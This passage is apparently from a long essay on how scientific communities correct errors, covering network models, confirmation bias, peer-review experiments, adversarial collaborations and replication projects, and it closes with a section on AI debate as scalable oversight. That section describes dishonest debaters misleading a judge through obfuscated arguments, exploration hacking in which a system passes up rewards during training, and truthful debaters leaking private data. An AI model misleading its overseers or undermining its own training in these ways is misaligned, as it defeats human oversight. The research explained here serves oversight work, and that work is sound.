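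Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Most researchers then stopped looking for a bacterial cause. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified its role only in the 1980s, in work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. If a few more researchers had doubted Palmer's result in 1954, the discovery might have come decades earlier, though we can say this only because we now know he was wrong.

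Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers and found that isolation helped only when the problem was hard, the group small and the samples small, so it would be rash to conclude that scientists should talk to each other less. With six clinicians, the ring's advantage fell to about two percentage points if the new drug worked for 51 per cent of patients, and disappeared at 53 per cent. With a hundred clinicians and Zollman's original drugs, the ring always reached the right answer and the connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

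A community also usually cannot tell beforehand whether isolation would help, because that depends on how much better one drug is, which is what the community is trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore call reduced communication a "robustly poor recommendation". They prefer larger groups, larger samples, or clinicians who sometimes test the drug they think is worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, full communication does better than a ring network once researchers explore in this way.

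They do accept a more general lesson from Zollman, that a group benefits from transient diversity, a period in which its members disagree and keep testing several options. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to many other influences that can keep a group from settling too soon, including noisy communication and people's reluctance to change what they are doing.

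### How much stubbornness helps

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, is another source of transient diversity. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added it to a version of Zollman's model in which all agents see each other's results. The agents choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 49.9 per cent of the time, and they must learn about both.

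When a colleague reports a result, an agent first calculates how probable that result was, given her current beliefs. She then accepts the report with probability λᵗ, where λ is the probability she calculated and t is the strength of her bias. If t is 0, she accepts every report. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the report with probability 0.56 when t is 0.25 and 0.32 when t is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

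Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting, for values of t up to 0.75. The more biased the agents were, the more often the group agreed on the better option. Agents who favoured that option were slower to abandon it after bad luck, so the group kept testing it and eventually had enough evidence to convince everyone. But biased groups took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some of the most biased had still not agreed after 30,000. A hospital that needs a decent treatment this year might prefer unbiased doctors, even though they are more likely to settle on the second-best drug.

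The benefit disappears if the bias is too strong. In another version, the agents always reject results that seem too improbable, instead of occasionally accepting them. Some groups then split into two camps that never agree, because those who prefer the worse option ignore the results that could change their minds. The group benefits only if its members resist contrary evidence for a while but still accept some of it.

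Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether any of this carries over to real groups. Their agents are all equally biased and report their results honestly. The agents also begin with random opinions, so at first their stubbornness protects both options. Real scientists may all have learned the same theory from the same teacher, in which case their stubbornness would protect only that theory.

### A colleague whose mind is made up

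Gabriel and O'Connor's agents are stubborn about their current beliefs, but evidence can still change those beliefs. A researcher whose salary depends on one conclusion may hold to it regardless of the evidence. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added such a researcher to a community of honest truth-seekers in a model like Zollman's. They conclude that a single intransigently biased agent prevents the community from ever converging on the truth.

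One biased clinician can lead the whole group to the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten clinicians each test the new drug on 1,000 patients a round. Nine are honest and report 501 cures on average. The maker of the old drug pays the tenth, who reports 485 on average. The average over all ten is 499.4, so the better drug appears slightly worse than the old one. More rounds do not help, because the biased clinician's share of the reports stays the same, and the clinicians only become more certain of the wrong answer. Once the honest clinicians give up on the new drug, all new evidence about it comes from the paid clinician.

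Nobody could detect the bias from one report, since luck alone could easily produce 485 cures, but after 25 rounds the funded clinician's average would stand out clearly from the others'. One of the two solutions Holman and Bruner explore uses such differences to let agents choose whom to trust. The risk is that a scientist who trusts only colleagues whose results resemble her own will shut out honest critics with unexpected findings as well as the industry's agent. Rosenstock and colleagues also note that when a biased agent is present, well-connected communities do better than sparse ones, which is the opposite of what Zollman found for honest scientists.

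The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that a group can become more reliable when values push its scientists towards predetermined conclusions, even if those values impair each scientist's own thinking. Gabriel and O'Connor's results support this possibility, but Holman and Bruner's show that it cannot hold for every bias, especially one that evidence never changes and that funding can keep adding to one side of a debate.

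### Spreading the biases evenly

Miriam Solomon's *Social Empiricism* (2001) offers a standard for judging the distribution of biases. She calls anything that inclines scientists towards a theory a "decision vector". Empirical decision vectors come from a theory's empirical successes, the predictions and explanations it gets right. Non-empirical ones, such as ambition, ideology and loyalty to a teacher, have nothing to do with evidence. While a community is still divided between theories that each have some success, Solomon thinks the empirical vectors should be distributed in proportion to each theory's successes, and the non-empirical ones equally across the theories. She does not ask scientists to get rid of their non-empirical influences.

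Suppose sixty geologists disagree about two theories. Thirty follow the evidence, which leads twenty of them to theory B and ten to theory A. The other thirty follow their old supervisors. If those thirty split equally, B wins by 35 to 25, and the evidence has decided the outcome although half the geologists ignored it. If 25 of them have supervisors who favour A, then A wins by 35 to 25, even though the individual geologists are no more biased than in the first case.

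Solomon's condition explains why random opinions are convenient in the models and why a company's money is harmful. It is hard to apply because someone has to list every influence on a community and judge how strong each one is, and those judgments may be biased. Cancellation, like averaging, does less than mutual checking because it doesn't correct faulty measurements that both theories rely on.

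### What happens to individual bias

Individual bias tends to cancel out if:

- checkers have different blind spots, and somebody can tell good objections from bad ones. This follows from arithmetic, but only observation can show whether a real community is like this.
- rewards draw some scientists to neglected methods, and scientists know what their colleagues are working on and can recognise a right answer. The evidence for this comes from models only.
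- people on both sides are moderately stubborn, some contrary evidence still gets through, and there is no hurry. This also comes from models only.
- loyalty, ambition and other non-evidential influences favour competing theories equally. Solomon supported this condition with case histories, including the dispute over continental drift.

It tends to persist if:

- all the checkers share a blind spot, in which case adding more of the same kind does not help. This is arithmetic too, and the ulcer researchers who relied on Palmer's study are a probable example.
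- everyone abandons an option early, so that nobody collects the evidence that would revive it. Models show how this can happen even to rational scientists, and the ulcer case resembles it.
- people reject unwelcome evidence outright. The claim that this produces permanent camps comes, in this form, from models only.

It tends to grow if:

- someone with a fixed interest keeps adding slanted results to the evidence that everybody uses, while honest researchers move on to other things. The claim that one such person can keep a whole community from the truth comes from models only.
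- scientists earn credit for quick and striking results before anyone has checked them. Heesen's model predicts this, and the many findings that other scientists have failed to replicate suggest that it happens.

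## How well scientists correct one another in practice

Real referees find errors about as often as the ten invented checkers, each of whom found 30 per cent. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. On average the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29 to 33 per cent.

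Training some of the *BMJ* reviewers, either face to face or with a self-study package, hardly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied considerably between trials. Adding reviewers would help more than training them. If reviewers missed errors independently, three would find about two thirds of them. But the *BMJ* reviewers were especially poor at spotting errors about the context of a study, which suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

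Counts like these may understate what reviewers notice. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described putting eight errors into a paper and sending it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the 300, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked. Reviewers who reject a paper do have little reason to go on listing its faults. But in the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40 per cent of the others.

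Referees don't seem to do much better when nobody has planted errors in a manuscript. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* examined 119 real manuscripts about clinical trials. Two experts judged whether each manuscript was adequate on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome they were measuring. The journals' usual referees agreed with the experts on an average of 5.03 points, where random guessing would give 4.5. People who had never reviewed a trial, but who had an online checklist, agreed on 6.39.

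### Friendly and hostile referees

Referees tend to look harder for errors when they dislike a paper's result. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this on 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists recommended rewarding children for good work, while their critics claimed that children lose interest in a task once the rewards stop. Mahoney wrote up a fictitious experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. All the referees read the same introduction and methods, but one group saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed interested after the rewards stopped. Another group saw the graph with the labels on two curves swapped, so that rewards appeared to have done harm.

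He received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, the referees rated the methods at 4.2 on average when they liked the result and 2.4 when they did not. They typically recommended publication after moderate revisions if they liked the result, and rejection or major revisions if they did not.

Because of a typing mistake, the experimenter had, according to the manuscript, divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only three of the twelve referees who read the welcome result pointed this out, compared with ten of the fourteen who read the unwelcome one.

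Mahoney thought his findings reflected badly on peer review, but they support Hull's view. They also directly compare how referees treat results they like and dislike, which Hull's study of a journal's editorial records could not do. On these figures, two friendly referees working independently would catch the mistake 44 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for one friendly and one hostile referee. The groups were tiny and there was only one mistake to find, so the percentages are rough. The hostile referees also unfairly marked down methods that others had praised, so an editor should give more weight to a hostile referee's list of faults than to the referee's recommendation.

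Mahoney's referees also disagreed with one another much more than they expected. They predicted their ratings would correlate at about 0.7, but the actual correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.30. Mahoney warned against treating agreement as the solution, because referees who shared a bias could agree perfectly.

A later experiment found such a shared bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the paper described a fictitious trial of antibiotics after surgery. In the positive version one treatment did better, and in the other there was no clear difference. At one journal, 98 per cent of reviewers given the positive version recommended it, compared with 71 per cent of those given the other. At the second,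 the figures were 97 and 90 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Reviewers also scored the identical methods section higher in the positive version, and overlooked more of the five planted errors there.

An editor could counter the bias Mahoney found among behaviourist referees by also choosing referees who oppose behaviourism. Choosing referees from opposing camps would not have removed the bias that Emerson and colleagues found, because no rival school of surgeons prefers inconclusive results.

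### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

Where no opponent exists, an editor or a committee can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, whatever she thinks of it herself. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared discussion groups in which one member sincerely dissented with groups in which a member had been told to dissent. The sincere dissenter stimulated better and more original thinking than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the view she had been assigned. In a companion study, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

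Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three on a business decision. When all three members began with the same preference, they mostly asked for information that supported it. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency, but a member who had really preferred another option from the start reduced it more.

One likely reason is that people can discount a devil's advocate. They know she would have objected to anything, so they learn little from her objection about whether something is wrong. A sincere dissenter has looked at the same facts and reached another conclusion, which needs explaining. Neither experiment shows that groups with sincere dissenters get closer to the truth about a scientific question, since the researchers measured how people thought and what information they sought. But the results support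 Hull's and Longino's emphasis on critics who really see things differently.

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber theorize that people need others to test their ideas because individuals are poor at testing their own. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* describes a task by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people hear that the numbers 2, 4, 8 obey a rule and must discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects that each number is double the last will usually propose 3, 6, 12, which fits. She would learn more from 1, 2, 3, which breaks her suspected rule but still fits the real one, that the numbers increase.

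Mercier and Sperber argued in 2011 that such failures make sense if reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Someone trying to persuade others needs reasons for her own side and can leave her listeners to find the flaws. The listeners need to be demanding, or they would be too easily persuaded. On this "argumentative theory", people should be lazy critics of their own arguments and good critics of other people's.

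Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. They then judged what they thought were other people's answers and reasons, but one answer and the reasons for it were their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they were more discerning and not just contrary.

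Groups can benefit from this. In another of Wason's puzzles, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9 per cent of students solved it alone, while 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. But most people accept the puzzle's answer once somebody explains it, and few scientific disputes can be settled so easily. In Mahoney's experiment, the referees who agreed with the paper's conclusion were judging a stranger's work, which should have made them discerning, yet three quarters of them missed the misprint. It seems that a critic must dislike the conclusion as well as be someone other than the author.

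### Opponents who agree on a test

Opponents can also decide together what would settle their dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, people from both sides design a study and write down in advance what each side expects. This leaves them less freedom to reinterpret the outcome than Eddington had with his photographs.

In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez worked together to resolve a conflict between their findings. Erez had found that people work harder towards goals they help to set, while Latham had found that helping to set them makes no difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments and found that their results had differed mostly because of the instructions given to participants. Latham's experimenters had explained why an assigned goal was reasonable, whereas Erez's had simply announced it. Both accepted this explanation and co-authored the paper reporting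 the experiments.

Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth reached a similar settlement in 2023. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' daily happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so, and Kahneman narrowed his conclusion to that group. They attributed the earlier result to survey questions that could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness.

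A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. They predicted that areas there would stay active and synchronised for as long as a person saw the image.

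The Cogitate Consortium, a team committed to neither theory, agreed these predictions with both camps and registered them before collecting the data. It published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull.

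Each theory passed some tests and failed others. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the sustained synchronisation that integrated information theory required did not appear. The prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing a person saw, as the workspace theorists expected. But it carried little about some other features, such as which way an object faced, and there was generally no second burst of activity when the image disappeared.

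Neither side gave up its theory. Defenders of each stressed the predictions that had come out right and attributed the failed ones to limitations of the experiment. Relations between the camps got worse. After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers, some of them supporters of rival theories, signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly because news reports had presented it as a leading theory that had survived a serious test.

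The test can still be useful even though the theorists kept their positions. Kahneman, who had promoted such collaborations for two decades, did not expect them to convert the participants. Students and researchers in neighbouring fields who have not yet taken a side can use the result. They now have a public list of failed predictions that each theory's own defenders had endorsed beforehand, and they can ask whether the excuses offered for those failures lead to new predictions. The field can correct itself even if a few people never change their minds, as happened with evolution in Britain, but it is still unclear whether it will.

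The three cases suggest that scientists concede more easily when both sides turn out to have been partly right. Latham, Erez, Kahneman and Killingsworth all had good data of their own. Scientists find it much harder to give up a theory on which they have built a career and a laboratory.

### Half the findings replicate

Few published findings are ever checked so thoroughly. The best recent evidence on how they fare after publication, when Hull expected the severe testing to happen, comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and 291 co-authors tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in well-known journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications were large enough that the typical one had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size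 first reported.

The replications met the usual criterion for success, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, for 49.3 per cent of the papers. The median correlation between the variables fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Twelve other definitions of success gave rates between 28.6 and 74.8 per cent. The biologist Tim Parker, who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller projects.

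A failed replication does not prove that the first result was false. The second study may have failed by chance or differed in some way that mattered. Some decline was also inevitable because the team chose only positive results, which include more lucky results than unlucky ones. But in a subsample of 200 papers where the team counted every claim, about 90 per cent of the claims were significant. Authors and journals had therefore done most of the selecting before SCORE began, as one would expect if referees generally prefer positive results.

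Findings in laboratory biology may be no more reliable. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used three common methods. Of the 47 experiments with valid replications, between 15 and 45 per cent were successfully replicated, depending on the criterion. The original effects were typically 60 per cent larger than those found in the replications.

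Research on the immune system of fruit flies is more encouraging. EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* describes a six-year project in which the immunologist Bruno Lemaitre and his colleagues extracted over 1,000 claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. Later publications had confirmed 61 per cent of the claims and challenged only 6.8 per cent, although many had no published follow-up. These laboratories study the same animal and often need one another's results, which is the situation Hull had in mind. Still, researchers publish confirmations more readily than contradictions, so the literature may make earlier claims look more reliable than they are.

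Duede and Evans argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators understand and trust one another's work better, but their confirmations are less independent. If two laboratories breed flies from the same stock and follow the same protocol, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. But a laboratory that shares nothing with the first may be unable to repeat the experiment. Duede and Evans also worry that open data and code, which make checking easier, can lead a field to settle on one dataset and neglect the alternatives.

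### Why there is so little checking

Scientists often cannot check a result because they do not have the data or code. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers that SCORE assessed. When both data and code were available, repeating the analysis gave at least roughly the published result for 91 per cent of papers. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figure was 38 per cent. Some of that gap may be due to mistakes in the rebuilding, and some may arise because careful authors are more willing to share their data and code.

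Asking authors for their data and code does not solve the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent. Journals in the social sciences have since tightened their rules on sharing, so newer papers may do better than those in SCORE's sample.

Even a scientist who has the data may have no good reason to spend time checking them. Suppose that a published result has an even chance of being wrong, that checking it takes three months, and that twenty laboratories would each waste one month if they relied on a wrong result. The field as a whole expects to lose ten months, so a three-month check is worth doing. But each laboratory expects to lose only half a month and will not spend three to avoid it, so each leaves the check to the others. If one laboratory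 planned to spend a year on work that relied on the result, as Ferrer did with Marsh's assay, its expected loss would be six months and it would have a reason to check first. Scientists' dependence on one another's results therefore leads to checking mainly where a few people depend on a result heavily, and much less where many depend on it a little.

Credit could motivate scientists to check one another's work, but the SCORE replication paper describes a research culture that rewards novel findings and discourages error correction. A successful replication confirms what people already believed, and when a replication fails, people argue about whether it was done properly.

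Errors can also persist after critics have exposed them. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* discusses the Hawthorne effect, the supposed tendency of workers to produce more because they know that researchers are studying them. Critics have attacked the original interpretation for years, but authors mostly cite the favourable accounts. In Longino's terms, the critics had a venue, but their criticism got little uptake. A short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which said that addiction was rare in patients treated with narcotics, had more serious consequences. Authors repeatedly cited it as evidence that opioids were safe, and this probably contributed to the opioid crisis in North America.

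Knowledgeable people can often tell which results are shaky, but the ordinary system of publication gives them little reason or opportunity to say so. As part of SCORE, two teams asked people to predict which findings would replicate, one through structured group discussion and the other through a betting market. The predictions were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time on the best measure for each method. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the findings failed to replicate.

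### Has Hull's mechanism failed?

A critic could say that all this refutes Hull, who wanted to explain how science actually works. The scientists whose papers SCORE sampled were the kind of ambitious people he described, competing for space in well-known journals. Yet about half of their papers failed a careful test years after publication, and it took a defence agency and 865 researchers to establish this. Hull's defenders can always reply that some condition was missing, but if they say so every time, no evidence could ever count against him.

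Hull expected scientists to leave most findings untested, so on his account errors should survive in papers that people cite without relying on them. The evidence is more favourable to him where scientists have reason to check a claim. Hostile referees caught a misprint that friendly ones missed, and fly biologists, who build on each other's findings, have confirmed most of the claims in their field.

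The second reading is more convincing as an assessment of Hull's mechanism, because one can tell that the conditions it needs are missing without knowing which results are wrong. For example, one can see that authors withhold data or that journal editors have little interest in replications. But Hull also thought that his mechanism explained the success of science in general, and that claim now looks too strong for much of social science.

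Hull's defenders could answer the charge of making excuses by predicting where errors will come to light. If Hull is right, scientists should expose a false result sooner when other people's experiments depend on it than when other authors merely cite it. Researchers could test this on the findings that SCORE failed to replicate. They would have to separate the papers that built on each finding from those that only mentioned it, then see which authors had noticed that something was wrong.

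## Debate between AI systems as a method of oversight

A laboratory that relies on a false result may find out when its own experiment fails, but someone who asks an AI system a question she cannot answer herself may get no such warning. This is a practical problem for companies that train AI systems partly by having people rate the systems' answers. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, training will reward both. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system.

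In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, arranged tasks by how hard they are to supervise. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show a machine what to do. For others, such as a backflip, a person may be unable to do the task but can recognise when a robot does it well. In harder cases, such as judging a long argument, a person may miss a flaw unless somebody points it out, and the criticism may also have a flaw that somebody else has to point out. The researchers thought the natural limit of this series was a debate in which each side keeps criticising the other until a person can see who is right.

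### The game and its central assumption

In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both benefit by agreeing to mislead the judge. Developers would train the systems by having them debate each other many times, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Since human judges are slow and expensive, a model trained to predict their verdicts would judge most of the debates.

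Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about either point. Each debater chooses the line of argument most likely to win, rather than listing everything that could be said about the two places. If Bali survives the best objection a strong opponent can find, it would probably survive the others. After training, a user may need only the first answer, because a debater that expects a challenge should open with an answer it can defend.

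Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and fail for others. A tobacco company may be able to invent objections faster than scientists can refute them, but debate has a rule against this tactic. A debater can win by exposing a single false statement, even if its opponent has made ten others, so flooding the debate with bad arguments only gives the other side more to attack.

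The rule does not help a debater that cannot find the false statement. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagined a debater that claims there are no black swans when exactly one exists. Its opponent could win by pointing to the bird, but only if it knew where to look.

### Eight numbers

Suppose a judge has time for a few small additions and can look up one number on a list. The list 3, 8, 5, 9, 2, 7, 4, 6 sums to 44, but one debater claims 45. The rules require this debater to split the list in half and state the sum of each half. The true sums are 25 and 19, but the judge would see that these add up to 44, so the debater says 26 and 19. The honest debater challenges the 26.

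The liar now has to split the first four numbers, which are 3, 8, 5 and 9. It says correctly that the first two add up to 11, but falsely that the next two add up to 15. The honest debater challenges the 15. At the third split the liar has to state single numbers, and it says 5 and 10. The honest debater challenges the 10, and the judge looks up the fourth number on the list and finds a 9.

The lying debater could not have removed the error by putting it elsewhere in the list, because if the subtotals for two halves add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. A debater who claimed the true total, 44, could answer every challenge truthfully, and the judge would find that the last number matched. The judge never has to add up the list herself. Each doubling of the list requires only one more split, so a list of a million numbers would take about twenty splits.

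Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to a hundred binary digits, far too many for anyone to test. But a debater who misstates how many of them are prime must also misstate the count for at least one half of the range, then for one quarter of it, and so on. After a hundred splits, the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime, which a judge with a computer can check quickly.

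The general result comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer that quickly, given the right supporting evidence. To state their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and accepts or rejects the first debater's case. A judge without help can solve problems in P, and a judge with one adviser can solve problems in NP. If a second debater can reply, the first wins when

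∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that it can make some statement x that the judge will accept whatever reply y the opponent gives. Longer debates add more alternating statements. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

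The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that the judge's limited ability to solve problems need not be the obstacle, provided she can reliably check the last step.

### Errors that neither side can find

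*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work on a large piece of software. One debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a step that calls an existing code library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company uses a different version. A human judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

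Here the reviewer knows where the fault is, just as the honest debater knew which half of the list was wrong. Suppose instead that a debater supports a false conclusion with a thousand steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but if it must challenge one step, it has only a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. It could insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

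This is an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. The liar doesn't need to know where the error is, so lying can be easy even when neither side can refute the lie. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. Ferrer was similarly stuck when her screening test failed, but she could run a new experiment, which is not an option for debaters who can only exchange arguments.

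*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, which is to make a debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The protocol limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The debater with the right answer has a strategy that succeeds with at least a certain probability whatever its opponent does, and it can compute that strategy within a set time, whereas the 2018 theorem allowed it unlimited time. The drawback for software is that its author would have to document how and why every part of the code works, including parts that nobody disputes. The method also covers fewer problems than the original theorem.

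Prover-estimator debate keeps the shorter arguments but gives the two sides different jobs. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way.

In the case of the thousand steps, Bob can give each step a 0.999 probability of being true. This is a reasonable estimate if one unknown step is false, and it is compatible with the conclusion being certainly false. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she cannot show that any particular figure is wrong, and Bob wins without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

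However, Bob could assign the same probabilities if all thousand steps were true. Each would be wrong by only 0.001, so Alice would gain little by challenging any of them, and she would lose with a sound argument. To win, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion is not much affected by small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Suppose she supports her code with a thousand tests, and the code is good enough if at least 900 give the right result. If Bob gives each test a 0.999 probability of doing so, he expects one failure on average, and the chance of more than a hundred failures is below 1 per cent, however the failures are related. To make the conclusion doubtful, he would have to lower the average probability to about 0.95, and Alice could then challenge a figure that was clearly too low.

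The method is therefore useful only if arguments are stable. Without stability, the judge will reject some true claims, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average. It is not known whether important questions usually have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, while a case built from many separate experiments is more likely to be stable. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

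In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide it correctly. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If a circuit of about a million logic gates could compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. The result assumes that the judge reads those bits correctly.

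*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to the whole approach because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one is truthful, and both assumptions may be false. It proposes instead that the judge question a single system, which has to prove its answer. The calculation behind the answer may consult human judgement or a database, but only if the result would stay the same were a small proportion of the replies wrong, or if the replies follow a simple mathematical pattern.

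Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also use a single system but allow for mistakes by the person checking it. They point out that formal analyses of debate rule out such mistakes by treating human judgements as defining the right answer. In their model, a person asks about randomly chosen details and accepts the claim if enough of them pass. Suppose an organiser is checking a conference schedule with several hundred requirements, and a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of them. Twenty-nine random checks would reduce her chance of accepting a bad schedule to below 5 per cent. But if she wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, she will reject about a quarter of the good schedules.

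*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) deals with debaters that follow the rules and tell the truth but could still do harm by disclosing information they should not. For example, a debater could reveal a customer's password while truthfully defending a program. The correctness theorems do not rule out such disclosures.

### What a safety case would still need

Even a perfect protocol only determines which behaviour earns the most reward. In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. The team sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI system does research for its developer inside an offline data centre. It works for perhaps twelve hours, sends out a report resembling a research paper, and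 is then reset.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because debates and training continue.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

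The first claim could fail if a system avoided certain strong arguments during training, so that training never reinforced them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI wants an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the system is not passing up rewards in this way, but admits that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

The second claim depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and on people whose judgements are good enough. Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments to meet the first condition. UK AISI expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones will not, just as the misleading notice at the fair shifted every guess about the ox. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different subclaims, and a judge who saw only one branch of the argument would not notice.

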